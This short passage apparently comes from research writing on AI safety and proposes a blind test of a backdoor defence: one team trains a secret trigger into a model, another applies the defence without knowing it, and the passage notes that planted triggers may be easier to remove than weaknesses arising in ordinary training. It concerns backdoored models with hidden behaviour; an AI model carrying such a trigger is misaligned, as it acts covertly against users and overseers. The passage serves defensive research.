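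Researchers could test whether the defence removes hidden behaviour by having one team train a secret trigger into a model and another apply the defence without knowing the trigger. If the trigger still worked afterwards, a low attack success rate on other prompts would not mean that the hidden behaviour was gone. If the trigger stopped working, the result would be encouraging but limited, because a planted trigger may be easier to remove than a weakness that arose during ordinary training.
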